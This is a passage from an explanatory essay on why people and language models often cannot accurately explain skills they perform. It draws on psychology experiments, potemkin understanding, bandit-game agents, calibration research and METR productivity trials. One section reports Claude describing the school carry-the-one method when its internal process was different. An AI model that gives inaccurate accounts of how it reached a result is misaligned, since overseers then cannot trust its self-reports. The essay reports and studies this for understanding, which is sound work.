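The theory applies less well to people who never received an explanation. Taatgen and Wallach describe the traditional view of skill acquisition as a gradual move from stated rules to procedures. They argue that this view does not fit the sugar factory task, because the rule is so hard to find that learners have nothing to convert and rely on stored cases instead.

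### Teaching a usable rule

If the difficulty lies in turning a principle into a choice, instruction should help more when it comes closer to telling people what to choose. The halfway rule nearly tells them, and it did help people in the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, although their play was still far from perfect.

Later experiments tested more specific instruction in a version of the task where students ran a nuclear reactor. The equation was the same, with fuel pellets in place of workers and temperature in place of sugar, and the target was 6,000 degrees. In one experiment, 85 students practised on three days. Some began with a hint that gave the right amount of fuel for three of the twelve possible temperatures. Their average error was 725 degrees, against 1,665 for students who only practised. They also did better at the nine temperatures the hint didn't cover, with an average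 error of 742 degrees against 1,589.

Another group had no hint, but after every twenty trials they had to say how much fuel they would enter at each temperature, without being told whether they were right. On a written test at the end, their answers were clearly better than those of students who had only practised. Their error when running the reactor was also smaller (1,257 degrees against 1,665), but that difference could be due to chance. As in 1984, people's answers improved without a reliable improvement in control. With only about thirty students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

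In a second experiment, 21 students memorised the right amount of fuel for all twelve temperatures before practising, until they could write out the table twice without a mistake. They then controlled the reactor far better than 21 students who had only practised. When they had just a second and a half for each choice, their advantage shrank and fell just short of statistical significance.

The experimenters then changed the target to 8,000 degrees. The correct input is halfway between the present temperature and the target, so raising the target by 2,000 degrees adds 100 pellets to every entry in the table. The students could have kept using their table and added 100 each time, but most evidently did not.

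| Average error (degrees) | Target 6,000 | Target 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the table, then practised | 198 | 1,293 |
| Only practised | 1,325 | 1,324 |

The students with the table lost all of their advantage. Another group who had memorised the table but never practised did worse at the new target than either group in the comparison, so whatever carried over came mainly from practice.

However, nobody had taught these students the equation, and without it they had little reason to think that adding a constant would work. Someone who can recite a list of correct answers may fail when conditions change because the list, though easy to use, covers only one target. Someone who can recite the equation may also fail because, although it covers every target, applying it takes work on each trial.

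### When describing a skill harms it

Describing a skill may sometimes make people worse at it. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested this with 80 golfers in *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008). They split the golfers into higher-skill and lower-skill groups by their usual scores over nine holes. The groups averaged about 42 and 55 strokes, so even the better golfers were ordinary amateurs.

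Each golfer practised an unfamiliar putt until they made three good ones in a row. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about how they had done it. The others spent the time rating how pleasant they found words unrelated to golf. Everyone then putted again until they made another three in a row.

Higher-skill golfers who had described their putting did no better than lower-skill golfers, and needed twice as many putts to complete the task as higher-skill golfers who had rated words. Describing the putt had no measurable effect on the lower-skill golfers and, if anything, helped them slightly.

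Needing twice as many putts does not mean being half as accurate. If a golfer makes each putt with probability p, the average number needed for three in a row is

(1 − p³) ÷ (p³ × (1 − p)).

A golfer who makes two-thirds of their putts needs about seven attempts on average to make three in a row, while one who makes half needs fourteen. A moderate loss of accuracy could therefore have doubled the number of putts needed. That number also varies a lot by chance, which matters with only twenty golfers in each condition.

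Flegal and Anderson took their idea from research on verbal overshadowing, in which describing something that is hard to put into words makes people remember it less well. In the original experiment, people who described a bank robber's face were later worse at recognising it. Flegal and Anderson suggest that recalling a skill in words may temporarily suppress the memory system that runs it. Alternatively, the golfers may have kept paying attention to the parts of the stroke they had just described. If suppression is the cause, describing one skill should also disrupt other skills learned in the same session.

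A later experiment with 80 people who had never played golf produced a different pattern. Half learned to putt by starting close to the hole and moving back, so they made few errors. The others started far away and moved closer, so they made many errors and tried more ideas about what to do. Each person then either wrote about their putting for three minutes or did word puzzles before taking forty putts from a new distance.

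Writing had no clear effect on the people who had learned with few errors, though it should have harmed them if words interfere with nonverbal skill, because they had relied least on conscious rules. Among those who had made many errors, the people who did puzzles went from 24.8 successful putts in their last practice block to 30.5 at the new, shorter distance, while the people who wrote went from 26.3 to 28.8. The difference in improvement was statistically significant, but the writers had been ahead before they wrote anything, so regression to the mean may explain part of their smaller gain. When the experimenters adjusted for each person's progress during practice, the difference was no longer significant.

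Skill level seems to matter in fencing. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* reports that describing a sequence of movements helped novices recognise it on video, made intermediate fencers worse at recognising it, and had no effect on experts. This fits the golf result, although recognising a movement is different from making it. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson suggested that professionals might avoid the impairment because they have had a lot of practice at talking about their skill.

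Experts can also think about their technique without losing accuracy. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran had expert golfers adjust their putting technique. The timing of the stroke changed, but the golfers holed as many putts as before. An intermediate player may putt worse for a while after describing a stroke, but there is no good reason to expect this of skilled people in general.

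### Potemkin understanding

Explanation and use are easy to compare in language models, because a model both defines and applies a concept in text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many conceivable ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that only a person who understands the concept will get right. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a keystone.

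In the paper's notation, an interpretation f labels every possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. If a person's interpretation matches f\* on the keystone, it matches f\* everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if f = f\* on the keystone but f ≠ f\* somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

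Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, so the potemkin rate is the share of application questions that a model gets wrong for concepts it has defined correctly. They chose 32 concepts, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time.

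| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate: produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so doubling gives guessing a potemkin rate of 1. Classification therefore has the highest potemkin rate, even though the models made the fewest errors on it.

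In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write text in this scheme, its words did not rhyme. It correctly answered that they did not rhyme when asked about them.

The models defined almost every concept correctly, so no one could tell from the definitions which concepts they would be able to use. On generation, for example, potemkin rates ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL. These models were available in early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates should not be taken to describe the models of 2026.

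### Whether using a concept is just harder than defining it

Far more people can define a sonnet than can write one. Economics students can often define a dominant strategy but struggle to construct a three-player game in which only one player has one. A model may likewise fail to apply a concept because applying it is difficult, rather than because its understanding is superficial.

Mancoridis and colleagues answer this objection with examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme example is convincing because a person who can explain ABAB can usually find two pairs of rhyming words. But examples do not show how many of the errors are of this kind. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Some questions may be hard for anyone. For example, to test psychological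 biases, models had to judge posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and expert annotators decided the right answers.

The comparison with people also assumes that someone who passes a keystone can use the concept, but the sugar factory instruction experiment is a counterexample. A gap between explaining and doing is therefore not unique to language models, although failing to rhyme after explaining a rhyme scheme may be.

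Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as a definition. They then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. The stricter keystone improved the results only modestly. But requiring ten correct answers is a severe standard, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

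Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. In one test, a model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged whether it fitted. The average disagreement was 0.22 on the doubled scale, or about 11 percent of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that a model holds conflicting ideas of the concept. But someone who writes a bad sonnet and then notices that it doesn't scan has one idea of a sonnet and has failed to carry it out. Disagreement would also be expected if using a concept is harder than recognising it.

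In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The potemkin rate was 0.62, meaning that about 31 percent of the grades were wrong. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people related through a pair of brothers. One brother was the grandfather of the first person's father, and the other was the grandfather of the second person's mother. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, but wrongly rejected this answer when grading it. They are third cousins because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both.

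Mancoridis and colleagues treat the 0.62 as a lower bound, because a model may also judge its own wrong answers to be correct. It is less clear what quantity the 0.62 is a lower bound on. If both tests measured the same incoherence, models that did badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. Across the nine models given both tests, the correlation is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results provide no evidence that the tests measure a single flaw.

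The results show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it would apply the concept correctly, but they do not show that the models misunderstood concepts in a way no person could.

### Stating a strategy and doing something else

A better answer to the objection about difficulty comes from tasks where a model works out the right action and then only has to take it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a game with a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives a noisy reward with a different average, and the player has fifty presses to collect as much as possible. A player who settles on a good button too soon may never find a better one.

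A standard strategy for this game, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), gives every button a score that rises with its average reward and falls with the number of times the player has pressed it. In a common version,

score = average reward + √(2 × ln(total presses) ÷ presses of this button).

Suppose a player has pressed the red button ten times for an average reward of 0.5, and the blue button once for 0.3. The strategy now scores red at about 1.2 and blue at about 2.5, because one press gives little information about blue's average reward, so it chooses blue. It also tries every button once before repeating any.

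Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, write out this strategy, calculate the scores and then choose a button. The model calculated the right button in 87 percent of cases, but even then it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of the cases where its calculation was right, it made what they call a greedy choice, taking the best of the buttons it had already tried. By their definition, a choice can be greedy without being right only while some buttons remain untried, so in these cases the model had worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed an old one.

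Difficulty explains this gap less easily than it explains a failed sonnet, because the model had already done the hard part in the text just before its choice. The model did not follow its stated strategy, but greedy choices are not always bad. With twenty buttons and only fifty presses, models lost less reward than the UCB strategy did, because UCB uses so many presses to explore.

Writing out its reasoning helped Gemma2 27B, as talking had helped Berry and Broadbent's instructed participants. With ten buttons, the model tried about 65 percent of them when it reasoned in writing first and about 25 percent when it did not. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB strategy. It could use information about the buttons but rarely gathered more on its own.

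Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and choices that lead to reward. Both models lost less reward after training, and the smallest tried more of the buttons but still explored too little. The researchers had measured the gap between calculation and choice in the largest model, which did not have this training, so these improvements do not directly show how much practice narrows that gap. They tested only small and medium-sized models, and their figures, like the potemkin rates, describe the models of that time.

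Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. Schmied and colleagues trained two versions of a model on 32,000 games played by the UCB strategy, one with written reasoning before each choice and one with the choices alone. Both versions played nearly as well as UCB, so the model could learn to play well from examples without explanations.

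## Wrong explanations of skills people do have

Many of Berry and Broadbent's participants protested that they could not put their method into words. Someone who admits this warns an observer not to rely on her account. Other skilled people confidently give false explanations without any such warning.

### Typists and the keyboard

Skilled typists mostly lack knowledge of where the keys are, rather than hold false beliefs about it. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) tested what typists could report about key positions. According to Futility Closet's *Words Without Language* (2019), the typists typed 72 words a minute with 94 percent accuracy, but correctly labelled only about 15 letters on a blank keyboard. When asked about one letter at a time, they placed 79 percent correctly, which was still less accurate than their typing.

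Typing seems to supply some of the missing information. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists judged the direction from one key to another. Those who only imagined the keyboard made larger errors than those who typed the two letters first.

Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that novice typists do not seem to learn where the keys are. Anderson's theory of skill predicts instead that they begin by learning the locations and later stop needing them. If novices never learn the locations, a typist cannot label the keyboard for much the same reason that a manager with a look-up table cannot state the factory's rule. A blank keyboard may also test the wrong knowledge, since a typist needs to know which movement produces a T, not where T belongs on a diagram.

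### Catching a ball

To catch a ball coming straight towards her, a fielder has to decide whether to run forwards, run back or stand still. She can tell from her angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal she has to look to see the ball. Suppose someone throws a ball from her eye level, and it comes back down to that level two seconds later and 20 metres away. The table gives her angle of gaze from three places, ignoring air resistance.

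| Time since the throw | Ball will drop 5 m in front of her | Ball will reach her eye | Ball will drop 5 m behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 11° | 14° | 21° |
| 1 second (top of the flight) | 18° | 27° | 45° |
| 1.5 seconds | 21° | 37° | 90° |
| 1.9 seconds | 9° | 44° | already past her |

If the ball is going to drop in front of her, the angle rises and then falls. If it is going over her head, the angle rises faster and faster. If it is going to reach her eye, the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly, even while the ball is coming down.

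This last pattern follows from the ball's path. If the flight lasts T seconds and the ball's horizontal speed is v, then at time t its height above her eye is ½ × g × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is v × (T − t). The tangent of the angle is the height divided by the distance, so T − t cancels out:

tan(angle of gaze) = g × t ÷ (2 × v).

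The tangent rises at a constant rate, so the angle rises at a decreasing one.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, explain that people running for a ball choose a speed that keeps the angle rising in this way. A fielder running forwards speeds up if the angle starts to fall and slows down if it starts to rise faster and faster. She doesn't need to work out where the ball will land, because this strategy brings her there at the same moment as the ball. The strategy accounts for 99 percent of the variation in data from earlier studies of running fielders.

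### What catchers say they do

Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know where to go to catch a ball. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that answer was wrong. Some of the others credited experience but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they used the highest point of the ball's flight. They said they were in the right place if that point was halfway between them and the thrower, ran forwards if it was nearer the thrower, and ran back if it was nearer them.

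Nobody catches a ball this way. In the table, the ball reaches its highest point after one second, but the angle in the middle column rises smoothly through that moment, so the fielder cannot tell when it happens. Fielders also start running in the right direction before the ball reaches that point. Even if they could see the highest point, the halfway test would mislead them, because air resistance makes real flights lopsided.

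In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change as they watched a ball thrown from eight metres away. The students' descriptions scored as high as 98 percent for some flights, but only 28 percent for a ball caught in front of the eyes. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down, but anyone who ran in a way that made this happen would miss the ball. The students were as confident about this flight as about the others, and the seven who played for their university or region did no better than the rest. The percentages are rough, because the reported agreement among the three judges who marked the descriptions was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

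In a third experiment, nine students caught real balls while attending to their gaze. After each throw they chose one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved, so no judges had to mark their answers. Video of each student's catch nearest to eye level showed the angle of gaze rising throughout, more and more slowly. Only one student chose that description. Six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, which is a small mistake, since a rise that slows down can seem to stop. The other two said that it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

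Better questions helped somewhat. For balls caught in front of the face, average accuracy was 0.28 when people described an imagined catch in their own words, and 0.53 when they chose a description just after a real one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it is in the direction Shanks and St. John would expect. Their worry about sensitivity applies less to the confident wrong answers, because people who hold back a belief they only half trust do not usually assert the opposite.

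The fielders may also use some cue other than the angle of gaze. Reed and colleagues reply that any such cue must be closely related to the angle, so a person who was conscious of it could work out what the angle does. That assumes people would make the inference, but in the sugar factory task, people who had learned the principles often failed to work out what to enter.

Even the correct answers may not have come from experience of catching. A person who pictures the flight from the side may assume her gaze goes up and down with the ball, which is true if the ball drops short but not if it reaches her eye. Reed and colleagues think all the answers came from a theory of this kind, which would explain why people were equally confident in the right and wrong ones.

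### Whether explanations come from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had already argued that people explain their own judgements and behaviour in this way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People often misreport what influenced a judgement they have just made.
2. Outsiders who only hear a description of the situation name much the same influences as the people who made the judgement, whether those people are right or wrong.
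3. If people could observe how they reached a judgement, they should report its causes more accurately than outsiders can guess them.

Therefore, people's reports probably come from theories, which they share with outsiders, about what usually causes such judgements.

In one study supporting the first premise, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

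An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the other two premises. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters measured the real effects by comparing readers who had seen a detail with those who had not. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed what effect each detail would have.

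| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .84 | .14 |
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the outsiders' guesses about it were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson explain that our culture has clear ideas about what should affect a judgement of intelligence, so anyone can give the right answer. The other three ratings are stronger evidence for shared theories, because two groups with separate sources of information would be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

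The correlations are less precise than they look because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With five pairs, a correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant. Averaging also removes differences between readers. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and charmed another, both might report this correctly, but the effects on them and their reports would cancel out.

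Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report of a cause shows awareness of it only if the report is more accurate than an outsider's guess from a general description. This tests for privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The fielders' theory about the highest point of the ball's flight would fail this test, since it fits what a spectator sees from the side better than what a catcher sees.

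### Reports made during a task

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people can report accurately on their thinking if experimenters ask for the right information at the right time. In their model, a person can put into words whatever she is attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something she never attended to, she has to infer an answer.

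Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might say "seven forty-fives are 315", then "plus 450", then "765". She can report these numbers as she goes because she is attending to them, but she can't report how she remembered that seven fives are 35, because the answer just came to her. People attend to fewer of the steps as they practice, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

People can report very accurately on information they attended to. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule for sorting a card and then placed it. The placement differed from what they had said in only 11 of 34,408 trials. This is a favourable case, because people had just decided on the rule and only had to follow it.

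Ericsson and Simon argue that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the researchers' questions invited people to theorise. Some questions were about why a participant had behaved differently from people in another group, or how she would have reacted in other circumstances. She could not answer these from memory because she had never made the comparison. The same problem affects the job application experiment, because readers who saw the file with the coffee incident had never judged the applicant without it.

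The two sides also disagree about an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once, and the hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that this hint had helped. Some people also saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help, and all of them credited the twirling instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step did report the hint. Those who did not report it described the solution as arriving all at once, so they may have had no intermediate step to remember.

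Their positions are closer than this dispute suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They also expect people to name a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. They allow that people might do better if an experimenter alerted them in advance and interrupted them mid-judgement. Ericsson and Simon accept that people cannot report automatic steps, and that people asked for reasons or general methods after a delay may make up a plausible answer.

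They still differ over how much of a mental process attention reveals. The numbers people report while multiplying in their heads show most of their method, but people catching a ball attend to the ball and are not aware of the rule that controls their running. Reed and colleagues' third experiment is hard for Ericsson and Simon to explain, because the students attended to their gaze and described it immediately, yet most were wrong. Ericsson and Simon could answer that the ball was in the air for only about a second, and that people busy catching a ball have little attention to spare for their eyes.

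### A language model that describes carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mismatch when Claude, the company's language model, added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude instead used two methods at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other finding its last digit exactly.

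Suppose the rough route gives about 92. The other route uses only the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same result, so the model can be right without carrying a 1.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, since a person asked how Claude had added the numbers would probably have given the same explanation.

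The explanation doesn't accurately describe what the model did, but it is a valid way to add 36 and 59. The question "how did you work that out?" is also ambiguous, because it can be a request for a method the listener could use. A teacher who knows an answer by heart might also reply with the school method, without being mistaken about how she got the answer.

The evidence about Claude's method is indirect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model with easier-to-interpret parts, and checked their conclusions by changing activity inside the original. They gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that they are typical. The addition example therefore shows that a model can add correctly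 and misdescribe how it did so, but not how often models do this or whether they describe other processes more accurately.

Other language models add using methods not taught at school. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which can encode both a number's size and its position in a repeating cycle. A cycle of ten is enough to find the last digit of a sum. For example, starting at 6 on a dial numbered 0 to 9 and moving nine places forward leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circular representations to add.

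A correct explanation from Claude would not by itself have shown that it could observe its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a self-report to depend on the internal state it describes, so that the report would change if the state did. If Claude would describe the method taught in school no matter how it added, its description would fail this requirement even when it was true.

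An observer who believed Claude's explanation could still trust its answer to this sum, but might expect the wrong mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could also get 85 if its estimate were too low, or just as easily 105 if it were too high.

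## Reports of how well one performs

People can often see the results of a skill they cannot explain, so they may still be good judges of how well they perform. A fielder who is wrong about how she tracks a ball still knows whether she caught it. Someone managing the simulated sugar factory sees every output on her screen, and she could count how often she hit the target without knowing how she did it.

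But she would have to know what counts as a hit. Nobody told participants that near misses counted, so even a manager who followed the halfway rule perfectly might sincerely report that she was failing most of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent gives itself an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten tasks, then passes five. It expected eight passes, so it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its estimates also fail to discriminate between the tasks it passed and the ones it failed, because they were all the same.

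Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the success rate. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one passed and one failed task in which the agent gave the passed task the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Random estimates score about 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

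The table compares three agents that each pass five tasks out of ten.

| Agent | Estimates for passed tasks | Estimates for failed tasks | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all five | 80% on all five | 30 points | 0.5 |
| B | 50% on all five | 50% on all five | 0 points | 0.5 |
| C | 90% on four, 70% on one | 90% on one, 70% on four | 30 points | 0.8 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are no help in deciding which tasks to give it. Agent C is as overconfident as A, but an employer who keeps records will notice that it passes four in five of the tasks it rates at 90 percent and one in five of those it rates at 70. The employer can then read "90" as 80 percent and "70" as 20 percent. Records can correct A's average too, but the employer still can't use A's estimates to predict which tasks it will pass.

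Average overconfidence can hide errors that cancel out. If an agent estimated a 100 percent chance of success on the five tasks it failed and a zero percent chance on the five it passed, its average overconfidence would be zero. Expected calibration error avoids this by grouping tasks with similar estimates and averaging the absolute gap between estimate and success rate. For C the gaps are 10 and 50 points, so the error is 30.

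Both measures apply to single answers as well as whole tasks. For example, a person meets the zero-correlation criterion for implicit knowledge when her confidence in an answer is unrelated to whether it is right.

### How well people judge their own abilities

Most research on people tests whether those who rate themselves higher also perform better. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of self-rated and measured ability and found an average correlation of .29. If both measures follow a normal distribution, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating performs better about 59 percent of the time.

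The correlation was lowest (.09) for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, and highest (.63) for competence in a language. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains the difference. A language learner finds out quickly when a waiter does not understand her, but people seldom learn whether a stranger was lying to them. The .63 may be somewhat high, since *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies, found a correlation of .466. That is still well above the average for other abilities.

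Several features of the rating and the task go with higher correlations.

| Comparison | Correlations | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Specific or general self-rating | .28 or .18 | 7 |
| Objective or subjective measure of performance | .30 or .22 | 4 and 4 |
| Familiar or unfamiliar task | .32 or .26 | 2 |
| Simple or highly complex task | .32 or .20 | 2 |
| Self-rating after or before the task | .29 or .27 | 4 |

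A basketball player's rating of her free throws should therefore predict her free throws better than her rating of her athletic ability does. When she rates her athletic ability, she can think of whichever sport she is best at. But Zell and Krizan did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and some of the comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses.

People rated themselves about as accurately before the task as after it. People can't always tell from doing a task how well they did. Zell and Krizan also cite evidence that people with a low opinion of their ability find the same test harder than others who score equally well, so taking the test may confirm what they already thought.

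Measurement error lowers these correlations, as it does for explanations. In ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected figures, the correction raised the average correlation from .27 to .35. Vague rating scales may lower the correlations further. For example, two basketball players who both expect to make seven out of ten free throws may rate themselves 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, even though neither is mistaken about her shooting.

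### Whether the least skilled are the worst judges

A correlation between self-ratings and scores cannot show whether people overrate themselves, because it is unaffected by any error that everyone shares. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, compared self-ratings with scores on tests of humour, logic and grammar. People in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. The best performers underrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that weak performers lack the knowledge they need both to do well and to judge how well they did. For example, someone who does not know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and fail to notice what is wrong with them.

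Krueger and Mueller (2002) replied that the pattern, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, needs no such burden. Most people think they are better than average, and their ratings are only loosely related to their scores. Suppose that the typical self-rating at every level of skill follows one formula, with percentiles running from 0 to 100:

self-rating = 65 + 0.29 × (actual percentile − 50).

Under the formula, the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, will place themselves at about the 54th percentile, overrating themselves by about 42 points. The top quarter will place themselves at about the 76th, underrating themselves by about 12. This closely resembles the published pattern, although the formula treats good and bad performers alike.

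Some of the gap may come from luck on the test. Someone having a bad day can score in the bottom quarter but rate herself by her usual ability. An experimenter can remove this effect by grouping people by their scores on half the questions and measuring their performance on the other half. If the gap remains because people have little idea how good they are, weak performers do overrate themselves. The formula casts doubt only on the claim that lack of skill makes people worse judges of themselves.

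Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested that claim with 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took an intelligence test. If low scorers had less insight, their ratings should have been more scattered than those of high scorers, or less closely related to their scores. They found neither pattern and concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

Other evidence suggests that lack of skill does make people somewhat worse at judging their own performance. Kruger and Dunning gave some participants a short lesson in logic after a test, and the weak performers among them then judged more accurately how they had done. Regression to the mean does not explain this improvement. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) also found, in large samples, that a statistical model fitted better if it allowed weak performers to be worse at telling whether each answer was right. So most of the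 gap between weak performers' estimates and their actual results probably needs no special explanation, but they may still be slightly worse at judging their own work.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Some questions about performance are hard to answer even for an expert who watches her own results. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked experienced programmers how much AI tools sped up their work. Its trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

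Before the study, the developers' forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Afterward, their estimates implied that it had taken 80. The measured result was equivalent to 119 minutes. The margin of error was wide, from a 2 percent to a 39 percent slowdown, but even the low end contradicts the developers' belief that they had saved a fifth of their time.

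The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at .64 when they could use AI and .59 when they could not. Their mistake was in comparing how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it. No developer could observe both times, because each did a task only once.

Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the trial made the same mistake, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39 and 38 percent respectively. Nisbett and Wilson would say that everyone was relying on a shared theory that AI makes programming faster. The developers had better evidence, because they had recorded how long each task took. Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from those records, so a developer could have used her own to correct her overall impression.

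The slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025. A follow-up by METR (2026), which began in August 2025, estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They probably understate the time saved, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

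The follow-up data offer weak evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with more, even if they misjudge the size of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12 percent reduction in time on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6 percent overall.

People still report large gains from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

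Researchers can avoid relying on such reports by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, to make a piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This pilot compared two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

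### Language models forecasting their own success

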